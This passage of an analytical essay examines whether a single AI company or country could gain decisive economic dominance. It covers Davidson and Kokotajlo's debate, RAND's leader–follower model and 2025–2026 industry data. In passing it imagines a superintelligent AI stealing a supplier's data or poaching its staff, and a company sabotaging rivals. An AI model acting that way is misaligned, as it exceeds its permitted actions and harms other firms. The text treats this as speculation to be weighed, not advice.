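Davidson calls economic dominance a path to a decisive strategic advantage. One security researcher objected that the United States can't dominate Russia or North Korea, because both have nuclear weapons, even though its economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's. Davidson accepted that he should have discussed this, but replied that a country so far ahead economically would probably also gain a large technological lead, which might eventually let it disable its opponents' nuclear forces.

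In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is roughly how long countries have recently taken to double their output. But twice the output implies such a lead only if better technology accounts for the difference. The same arithmetic would put the United States more than a century ahead of Russia, which is wrong because much of the difference in their output has other causes, including population.

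They also discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in building automated industry. If so, a country that was second to develop human-level AI could still be the first to build a dominant industrial base around it.

### One company against the world

Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get ahead through a software intelligence explosion, then protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. By then AI would do far more mental work than people, so the company would control almost all of the world's mental work.

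It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. Davidson values the total at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output. No company could buy that much, so this one would have to build machines that build more machines. He supposes it acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up. Nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion, so its capital would have to double about once a month.

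The next table compares this with slower rates, assuming that the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow at all.

| Time for capital to double | Company's capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 4 months | $4.8 trillion | 2.9 years |
| 8 months | $2.2 trillion | 5.8 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Existing technology seems too slow for one country or company to outgrow the rest. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the first self-replicating robots would take about a year to double in number. In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses government tables of what each American industry buys from the others to calculate how fast factories, machines and robots could reproduce themselves if all output went into making more of them. With 2017 production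 methods, factories running around the clock and realistic delays, capital doubles every 1.2 years.

Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets producers choose methods better suited to an economy without human workers. They no longer need offices, they build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and they return to older techniques that use more labour and less equipment. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight months. One commenter arrived at five weeks by assuming producers make everything a fifth of its normal size, since many industrial processes run faster on a smaller scale. Even at that speed, Davidson's company would need about ten months.

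Construction times make monthly doubling especially hard to believe without new technology. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which is unusually fast. A company doubling its capital every month would have to double it five times in that period.

The target of $400 trillion may be too high, though, because it includes much capital, such as shops and offices, that would contribute little to an automated economy. If only a tenth of the total mattered, the company would need $40 trillion, and a doubling time of seven weeks would be enough. But the rest of the world would also be building machines during those months, and governments would have strong reasons to intervene against a company gaining so much industrial and military potential.

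Davidson expects the diffusion of technology to be less of a problem for a company than for a country. A company's managers can decide which sales to allow, while a country's companies compete with one another and spread technology in the process.

### Davidson's revision and Kokotajlo's stronger claim

After publishing the essay, Davidson decided that he had made the company's task look too hard. He had used the doubling time that robots might achieve when AI first matched human ability. But the company would have until its software advantage ended to overtake the world, and by then it would have much better AI and more experience with robots.

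In the discussion that followed, he described a more plausible case in which the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that at first double every month. For the company to reach $400 trillion in six months, each doubling would have to take about an eighth less time than the one before. He would still bet against the company on economic grounds, but less confidently.

Kokotajlo went much further, arguing that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world if it were six months ahead in a very fast intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He repeated his point that people would still copy at human speed, so their copies would be obsolete before they were finished. He added that spying would become harder, because no human employees would know the important secrets. He thought a single company might also succeed by selling drugs, films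 and software, spending the income on materials and labour, and keeping its best AI and machines for itself.

Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should also speed up copying, which is usually easier because the copier has a finished product to study. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind the leader's would be far too slow. Davidson granted that this was plausible during the software explosion. But software progress must eventually slow, and followers would then get AI of almost the same quality. If industry still had years of expansion ahead, they could catch up.

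Kokotajlo agreed that in that case they might catch up, or nearly so. But he expected the two explosions to overlap, so the leader would already have most of the useful factories by the time its rivals had comparable AI. He also admitted that his Israeli example was flawed, since the United States has more than ten times Israel's computing power and would probably catch up quickly.

They also disagreed about suppliers. Davidson pointed out that a company such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-best AI company. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could get around this by buying ASML, hiring away its staff or stealing its data. Davidson doubted that theft would work, because chip companies already guard against it and keep much of their knowledge on offline machines and in employees' heads. He thought replacing ASML's factories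 would take many months even with much better AI.

Kokotajlo's claim therefore requires machines that reproduce within weeks while rivals' AI is still far behind. The estimates from existing industry don't support such speeds, but they assume no new technology, and Kokotajlo expects the leader's AI to invent some. If machines take several months to double, the outcome depends much more on how quickly followers can copy the leader, which RAND's model of two competing economies treats as a separate variable.

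## RAND's two-economy model of leaders and followers

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether a leader would grow faster than its rivals could copy it. Sytsma models growth and copying with separate rates and works out which rates allow a lead to keep growing. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks only the ratio between them, so it can't show how fast the world economy grows.

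Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that economic feedback reinforces until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance soon enough to matter. The leader doesn't need military force or political ambitions, and a large outside shock could still end its advantage.

Such leads have eroded in the past. Britain lost its near-monopoly on machinery, and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. In January 2025, DeepSeek seemed to erode the American lead in AI by roughly matching the best American models. But as Sytsma points out in a summary of the study, a country that matches its rival's models may still have fewer chips to run them on and fewer businesses that use them.

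### The four gaps

The model measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of zero means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. When a gap doubles, the ratio squares, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and sixteenfold after two.

The gap in income per person is

Δy = αΔk + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

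Δx is the gap in technology quality, which is how much each unit of labour produces, whether human or machine. Δz is the gap in deployment, or how much machine labour each economy adds to its human workforce. Δk is the gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. A fourth gap, Δh, covers the chips, data centres and power that AI runs on. The gaps change as follows:

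dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

dΔk/dt = δ(Δy − Δk)

The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a head start. They last between three months and two years and then fade.

In the technology equation, λx is the rate at which the gap changes by itself. A negative value means the follower catches up by copying. At −0.14, half of the gap closes in five years. A positive value means better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The β term represents learning from use, where an economy that runs more AI gets more data and experience for improving it. Only AI that is running counts, so this term uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap.

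In the deployment equation, better technology makes AI worth using in more places, at a rate ρ. The leader's lead in deployment fades at the rate λz as the follower's businesses adopt AI. The model represents scarce hardware with the τ term, which slows deployment whenever the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware.

In the hardware equation, a richer economy builds more data centres, at a rate μ, while the follower catches up at the rate λh. Ordinary capital adjusts to income at a speed set by the depreciation rate δ. For example, a new lead of 1 in technology and deployment combined makes the leader about twice as rich at first, and 2.7 times as rich once its capital has adjusted. Sytsma also runs a version in which capital adjusts immediately, so Δy equals Δx + Δz.

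### How a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion

Suppose the head start has faded, λx is negative and hardware is plentiful. A technology gap of 1 pushes the deployment gap up until its own decay cancels the push. This happens when Δz equals ρ divided by the size of λz. A deployment gap of that size can in turn support a technology gap of β/|λx| times Δz. After one trip around the loop, the original gap of 1 has become βρ/(λxλz). The lead therefore grows if

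βρ > λxλz

Both λs are negative, so their product is positive. Use improves the technology, and better technology leads to more use, a loop Sytsma calls the development flywheel. This loop can widen leads faster than copying narrows them, even though each lead would shrink on its own.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't run more AI than its hardware allows, so Δh replaces Δz in the equations for technology and income. If ordinary capital adjusts immediately, the two equations that matter become

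dΔx/dt = λxΔx + βΔh

dΔh/dt = μΔx + (λh + μ)Δh

The term λh + μ appears because extra hardware raises income, which pays for some more hardware and so slows the decay of the hardware lead. As long as this sum is negative, the same reasoning as before shows that the lead grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In this reinvestment loop, better technology brings in income, the income buys hardware, and running more AI on that hardware improves the technology. A shortage of hardware can then protect the leader, because the follower is too poor to buy as much of it. If capital builds up slowly, the speed of growth changes but both conditions stay the same.

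Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of values. The table shows both conditions applied to two of them, and its last row is a new calculation for fast capital.

| | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.15 each | −0.2 each |
| Learning from use, β | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Effect of technology on deployment, ρ | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reinvestment in hardware, μ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
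| Plentiful hardware: βρ and λxλz | 0.08 > 0.0225, so the lead grows | 0.81 > 0.04, so the lead grows |
| Scarce hardware: βμ and λx(λh + μ) | 0.01 < 0.015, so the lead shrinks | 0.09 > 0.02, so the lead grows |
| Long-run income gap with scarce hardware | Halves every 32 years | Doubles every 4.5 years |

With plentiful hardware, the lead would grow in both cases. But the leader's advantage in deployment soon exceeds its advantage in hardware, so the condition for scarce hardware determines whether the lead grows. Under that condition, the lead stabilises in the first case, but a rise in μ from 0.05 to just 0.065 would make it start to widen.

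In the flywheel case, scarce hardware slows the leader but doesn't stop it. Once the gaps reach their long-run proportions, a twofold lead in income becomes fourfold after 4.5 years, sixteenfold after 9 and 256-fold after 13.5. Despite the name, most of the growth in the lead comes through the reinvestment loop.

The flywheel case also needs very strong learning from use. With β at 0.9, an economy that ran twice as much AI as its rival would improve its technology by 87 percent relative to the rival's in one year, before any copying. With β at 0.2, the relative improvement would be 15 percent. Sytsma lets β take any value between 0 and 1 because nobody has measured it for this kind of AI.

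### The simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain rate at random from a wide range and following the two economies for 20 years. The runs divide equally among four lengths of head start and two speeds of capital adjustment.

| Head start | Lead fades, fast capital | Lead fades, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
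| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs, the lead keeps growing but doesn't reach a hundredfold within 20 years. A longer head start or faster capital adjustment makes a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly affects whether the lead eventually fades. In these equations, that depends on the feedback rates, and the head start only determines how large the gap is when feedback becomes the dominant effect.

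A hundredfold gap after 20 years requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percent a year relative to the follower's. If the follower grows at 3 percent, the leader must grow at about 30 percent. These runs therefore usually involve explosive growth in the leading economy, so we can learn little from them about a world in which AI speeds up growth only modestly.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive λx, meaning that technology reinforced itself. The reinvestment loop was responsible for another 80, and the development flywheel for only two. The flywheel is rare because growing deployment usually runs into a shortage of hardware. Sytsma found that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology, though some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years without it.

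### Intervening late

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap after the leader had become five times as rich. One policy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by a fifth, lowers λx by 0.04 and makes hardware shortages more severe. The other policy, ecosystem containment, mainly reduces ρ by using technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

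| Policy at a fivefold gap | Strength | Hundredfold gap prevented, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap prevented, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial did not prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if technology was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it was not.

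The policies do poorly against self-reinforcing technology largely because the model assumes their effects are small. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the sampled values go up to 0.5. If λx is 0.3, the policy reduces it to 0.24, and the technology gap still grows by itself. Nobody has estimated how much real export controls would change λx. The 93 percent figure also depends on assumed effects, and on only about 80 runs.

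Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, in which strong denial works about a quarter of the time if it starts early. It fits the other runs less well. In those, strong denial works about equally well from any of the early starting points, and when it starts at a fivefold gap, it prevents three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial does.

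In the model, these policies also cost the follower nothing, and the leader never retaliates. In reality, a much poorer country could restrict the leader's chip supply only if it or its allies controlled something the leader couldn't easily replace.

### How much the sampled ranges matter

The simulations draw λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of draws are positive. Any positive λx satisfies the conditions for a growing lead, whatever the other rates are. The simulations therefore assume divergence in well over half of all runs before the economic feedback has any effect.

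Based on the published counts, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive λx. Of these, 1,942 (78 percent) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5.5 percent) of the other 1,500 or so. The lead eventually fades in more than half of those other runs.

Readers who think self-reinforcing technology is less likely than the sampling implies can therefore adjust the result. The adjustment leaves the spread of values within each group unchanged.

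| Chance that technology reinforces itself | Runs that reach a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 62.5% (the sampled range) | 51% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 0% | 5.5% |

The upper limit of 0.5 is also hard to justify. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software was doubling in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Automated research might quadruple this rate, adding 4.2 a year for a leader that alone had it. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying, which leaves about 0.5.

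This figure is how much the technology gap would grow each year while only the leader had automated research. But λx is growth per unit of existing gap, so setting it to 0.5 treats a temporary effect as permanent feedback that strengthens as the lead grows. If the follower automated its own research a year later and both then progressed at the same rate, the leader's head start would multiply the ratio of its technology to the follower's by about 1.65 and have no further effect.

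In the runs that diverge more slowly, the leader's income averages only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the growing gap meets the mathematical test for divergence. But a follower that is about 23 percent behind after two decades could still do a great deal, and the definition also requires that the follower be unable to recover, which these runs don't show.

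Income per person is also different from economic size, which depends on population too. If the leader's income per person is 100 times the follower's and their populations are equal, the leader produces 99 percent of their combined output, the level Davidson used for outgrowing the world. The leader's share falls to 96 percent if it has a quarter of the follower's population, and to 11 percent if it has one person for every 800 in the follower's economy.

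### Catching up from far behind

In the model, the follower closes a fixed share of the logarithmic technology gap each year. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) compare two other assumptions in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*. In the first, proposed by Nelson and Phelps in 1966, copying adds to a country's growth in proportion to the percentage by which the leader is ahead. In the second, called logistic diffusion, the benefit levels off as the gap widens, because very advanced technology is hard to use for an economy far behind the leader.

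The table shows how much copying adds to the follower's yearly growth in technology under each assumption, if the basic catch-up rate is 2 percent.

| Leader's technology compared with the follower's | Nelson and Phelps | Sytsma | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as good | 2% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 10 times | 18% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| 100 times | 198% | 9.2% | 2% |

Under the Nelson and Phelps assumption, copying becomes so strong that the follower eventually grows as fast as the leader and the gap stops widening. Sytsma acknowledges that this kind of catch-up could keep the gap finite, though very large. In the flywheel case, using the Nelson and Phelps formula for technology would stop the gap from widening only once the leader's income was about 150 times the follower's, so the leader would still dominate.

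Under logistic diffusion, the follower falls behind forever if the leader's innovation outpaces the follower's by more than copying can ever add. Benhabib and Spiegel found that data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 fit this version better. They used schooling levels in 1960 to identify 27 countries that should fall further behind the United States in productivity, and 22 did. By 1995, only four countries still had too little schooling to catch up. This evidence supports a limit on how much copying can help, but a rival with many engineers and a large AI industry has little in common with the countries that fell behind.

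The speed of copying may matter more than its exact form. With scarce hardware, the flywheel case stops diverging if λx is below −0.9, meaning that half of any technology gap closes within about nine months. The fastest copying Sytsma samples takes 2.3 years to close half the gap, but the follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* closes about 10.6 percent of the gap in AI capability each month through diffusion alone, or half in six and a half months.

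At that speed, the two economies would slowly converge even in the flywheel case. But the figure comes from a hypothetical scenario in which a rival six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. AI capability is also narrower than Sytsma's technology quality, which covers the productivity of the whole economy and probably spreads more slowly.

### Human bottlenecks and research hardware

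The main model assumes that machines can replace people completely. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that extra AI adds less to income while human labour still matters. This reduction disappears as machines become dominant, but only if the elasticity of substitution between human and machine labour is above one.

Suppose machines supply 99 times as much labour as people. With an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent increase in deployment still raises effective labour by 0.91 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase raises effective labour by only 0.01 percent, because the work left to people limits the total. Jones and Tonetti expect this kind of bottleneck to slow growth for decades.

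Such a bottleneck would slow the flywheel case but not stop it. If extra deployment added nothing to income, the income gap would still grow by about 10 percent a year in logarithmic terms, compared with 15 percent before. The gap would keep growing because learning from use continues and better technology in this model also makes human workers more productive. If technology improved only the machines, that growth would largely disappear too.

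A different omission makes the model too favourable to followers. Sytsma leaves out any direct effect of hardware on research, so chips improve technology only by running AI that businesses use. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States is only a few months ahead of China in AI research but has about nine times as much computing power. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast.

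Adding this effect would strengthen the reinvestment loop. In the stable gap case, the lead would start growing if the total effect of hardware on technology rose from 0.2 to just above 0.3. A large advantage in chips could therefore matter more than the model implies, even if the follower's best AI is almost as good as the leader's.

### What happens inside each economy

Each economy in the model produces a single good in competitive markets, and nothing prevents businesses from using AI efficiently. The equations are the same whether one company owns all the leader's AI or ten thousand companies do, so even a hundredfold gap between leader and follower is compatible with any number of companies or AI systems in the leading economy.

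Ownership could affect these rates. A monopolist might charge so much for AI that fewer businesses used it, which would lower ρ. Competing laboratories might spread improvements faster at home but leak more of them abroad. Sytsma takes the rates as given and leaves out market power, but acknowledges that economies of scale might concentrate the AI industry.

The model also leaves out trade in goods, alliances and third countries, any of which could change who counts as the leader. Suppose one country becomes a hundred times as rich as a rival, but a third country grows just as rich. The model would show the first country with a decisive advantage over the rival, but the world would still have two leading powers.

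In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models any number of companies or countries that improve AI and pass some of their improvements on to one another. Burtsev proves that the network can sustain self-amplifying progress even if none of its members could do so alone.

Suppose, for example, that each improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.5 at its rival. Each improvement then produces 1.1 new ones in total, so progress accelerates. But the company that made the original improvement is now only 0.1 ahead, so its lead quickly disappears. If each company instead got all 1.1 from its own work and shared nothing, their combined progress would accelerate just as much, but any lead would grow along with it. A model that tracks only the gap between the companies would show convergence in the first case, even though both were in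 an intelligence explosion.

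## The AI industry in 2025 and 2026 as evidence

AI companies try to keep their improvements to themselves, but for two years competitors have matched each leader within months. The measurements are rough and cover only models that companies choose to release.

### How far apart the leaders are

The research organisation Epoch AI reports that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, one point represents about 26 days of progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that seven points correspond to a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, so a five-point lead corresponds to about a 2.2-fold gain.

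Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174. The previous high was 169, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is a little over four months of progress, but by 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Converting points to months measures the progress that separates two models, but a rival's next model can arrive much sooner because the rival has already been working on it.

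The lead has changed hands several times. Of the 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one. Google's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days. OpenAI held the record for almost all of those 21 months but didn't pull away from its competitors. By mid-August 2026, eight companies had models within about six months of the best.

| Company | Best model by mid-August 2026 | Score | Months behind on the trend |
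|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so the order of companies with similar scores means little. New data can also change a score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, and by October it had 169.

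Positions can change quickly too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, nine points above the Gemini 3.8 Flash model of early September. At the trend rate, a nine-point gain takes almost eight months.

No company leads at everything. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics, with 170 points, but three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 valuable fields, including chip design and law, but found it bad at software engineering.

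Reasoning was the largest single advance of the period, and it is relevant to the dispute over whether one big insight could decide the race. The index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 a year afterwards. OpenAI made this advance first. DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than OpenAI's first two reasoning models 130 days after their release, though OpenAI had a better one by then. The insight sped up the whole industry and gave OpenAI a lead of a few months.

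### Chinese and open-weight models

Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came near the lower end of that range, because when it was announced in July 2026 it scored higher than any model released before March. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) noted that it also ranked third on a separate index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026), but a percentage difference in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores rise over time.

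Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points. Epoch AI converts this to four months, while the 14-point trend gives almost seven. The difference comes from how strictly one defines catching up. To get four months, Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

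An earlier estimate for 2023 to 2025 put the average open-weight lag at three months. So the lag didn't shrink when progress more than doubled in speed, and the gap in points grew, as the fixed-lag arithmetic predicts. This gives some support to Kokotajlo's concern that followers might not speed up along with the leader. But the change from three months to four is small, and the two estimates cover different models.

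The lag also varies by task. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI's staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks that the best closed models did well. But a model that is behind can still do harm. In another test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

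### What released models can't show

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figures may understate the lead of closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize more directly for public ones. Companies also withhold some of their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

Claude Mythos Preview, for example, scored 165 for cybersecurity in April 2026, three points above GPT-5.5, but it isn't among the models in Epoch AI's general trend. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before the public could use it.

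If all companies wait equally long before releasing their models, the measured gaps are correct. But if the leader uses each new model internally for three months before release and its follower releases at once, a measured lag of four months is really seven. The unmeasured part of the lead matters most for a software intelligence explosion, since a company can use an unreleased model in its own research.

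### Why the market might concentrate

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) is the main economic study of this market. It examines the costs of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The paper describes current competition as fierce but finds economies of scale and scope that may lead to greater concentration.

The main reason is that a model is expensive to train and cheap to copy. Suppose training costs $2 billion and each job costs $1 to run. A company that sells 2 billion jobs has an average cost of $2 per job, while one that sells 200 million has an average cost of $11. The larger company can profit at prices that would put the smaller one out of business.

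Customer data could strengthen this advantage. Users show a company where its model fails, the company improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. This could make one company's lead in customers self-reinforcing, which Korinek and Vipra call market tipping. The feedback is a commercial version of the learning from use in RAND's model, and nobody has measured the strength of either.

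Scarce inputs also limit entry. A new company needs experienced researchers and advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Nvidia. In *AI monopolies*, published in Economic Policy, Korinek and Vipra expect AI companies to have growing incentives to merge with their suppliers and with the makers of consumer products. A company that controlled several stages of production could refuse to supply its rivals.

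Rising training costs can reduce the number of competitors even if nobody behaves unfairly. Suppose customers pay the whole industry $40 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each company must spend $5 billion a year to keep up. That surplus can cover the spending of eight companies. If the surplus doubles every year while the cost of keeping up triples, it can cover only five companies a year later and three the year after that. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), a summary of a talk by Korinek, says effective computing power in training grows tenfold a year. Better algorithms supply part of that growth, so spending doesn't have to rise as fast.

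### Prices and switching

Current prices look competitive. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output, less than the model it replaced (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same, which is 20 percent less than GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The same job may still cost different amounts on different models, because some use more tokens than others.

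Older abilities lose value even faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, already matches GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises a study finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

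Low prices are good evidence that AI companies are competing today, but weaker evidence that the competition will last. If two companies sell equally good models and customers can switch easily, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the other, which pushes the price down until it barely covers the cost of running the model. Neither company then recovers its training costs, and one may have to leave the market. Open-weight models push prices down further, since any company with enough chips can sell access to them without having paid to train them.

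New companies have been able to enter so far. According to a wiki summary of the study, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, the study's own evidence includes a newcomer that reached the top in only 17 months. Competition also affects terms other than price. Anthropic dropped an unpopular data-retention policy when it released Fable 5.1, and an analyst cited by Hofferber (2026) attributed the change to competitive pressure.

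Integration can make a company less dependent on its suppliers, as the coding tool Cursor shows. According to Hofferber, OpenAI withdrew its models from Cursor after SpaceX bought the tool and so became a competitor. A business that depended on one supplier might not survive such a decision, but Cursor had already developed its own coding model, which rivalled GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price, according to the newsletter *Data Points*.

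### Who owns the chips

Computing power is much more concentrated among countries than AI ability is. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. That ratio of about seven to one is close to Parrack's estimate of nine to one. Smuggling has done little to change the ratio. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

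In the United States, several companies are spending on a similar scale. Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* lists their planned 2026 capital spending as about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent company), about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Amazon accounts for about 30 percent of the four companies' total.

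OpenAI and Anthropic had the best models in November but aren't among these four. They rent much of their computing power from larger companies, some of which also compete with them. Meta spends far more than Moonshot but scored slightly lower in August. Chips alone therefore don't determine the ranking, at least over a year or two. They may matter more once AI does most of the research, since the owner of more chips can then run more AI researchers.

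The distribution of chips could also change quickly. The computing capacity added each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually since 2024. At that rate, and ignoring chips that wear out, the past year's additions make up 60 percent of installed capacity. A country with 10 percent of existing chips that obtained 30 percent of the next year's additions would then own 22 percent of the total. A company that bought half of one year's supply would own at least 30 percent of the world's capacity. Growth this fast makes an existing lead in chips less secure and gives a rich buyer the chance to build a new one.

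### Are the leaders' models speeding up their research?

AI companies use their own models heavily. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, and Stewart describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. These reports reflect staff opinion and usage, but they don't measure how much faster the next model arrived.

The index is a more direct test. The trend predicted a top score of about 168 for mid-November. Fable 5.2 scored six points higher, a level the trend would have reached five months later. Its score lies just inside the range that Epoch AI expected to contain 90 percent of new records. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contribution to research could accelerate progress, but they stress that this score is only one data point. Before Fable 5.2, the top score had followed a straight line for two years while companies relied on AI for more and more of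 their coding.

AI also still lacks some abilities that research requires. In the test on Epoch AI's own work, the best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test with the two newest models, and neither met the standard for an employee. If these skills are also the bottleneck in AI laboratories, faster coding will only partly speed up their research.

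Even a clear acceleration wouldn't prove that one company was pulling ahead. OpenAI tied with Fable 5.2 within eight days, so OpenAI and Fable's developer were both about five months ahead of the trend. At least two companies therefore had access to whatever produced the jump.

### The effect on output so far

AI has changed total output much less than it has changed the AI industry. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom. If the economy grows by 2.5 percent a year, these gains equal about six and twelve weeks of growth. Most of the construction money went on imports, which don't count towards US output.

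Furman's estimate mainly reflects spending. A new data centre adds to GDP while builders work on it, whether or not its AI makes anyone more productive. The growth models depend on machines doing useful work, which should appear as higher productivity. Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

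These totals are compatible with much larger gains in particular jobs. Caixin Global's digest of the Stanford report mentions productivity gains of 14 to 50 percent. If AI makes people 30 percent more productive at tasks that account for 3 percent of the economy, output rises by only about 0.9 percent.

So far, output fits Jones and Tonetti's slow case better than it fits an economy about to reach 30 percent growth. But as Trammell and Korinek noted, a growth explosion that began in automated research would barely show in such data beforehand.

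### Ten thousand agents and one owner

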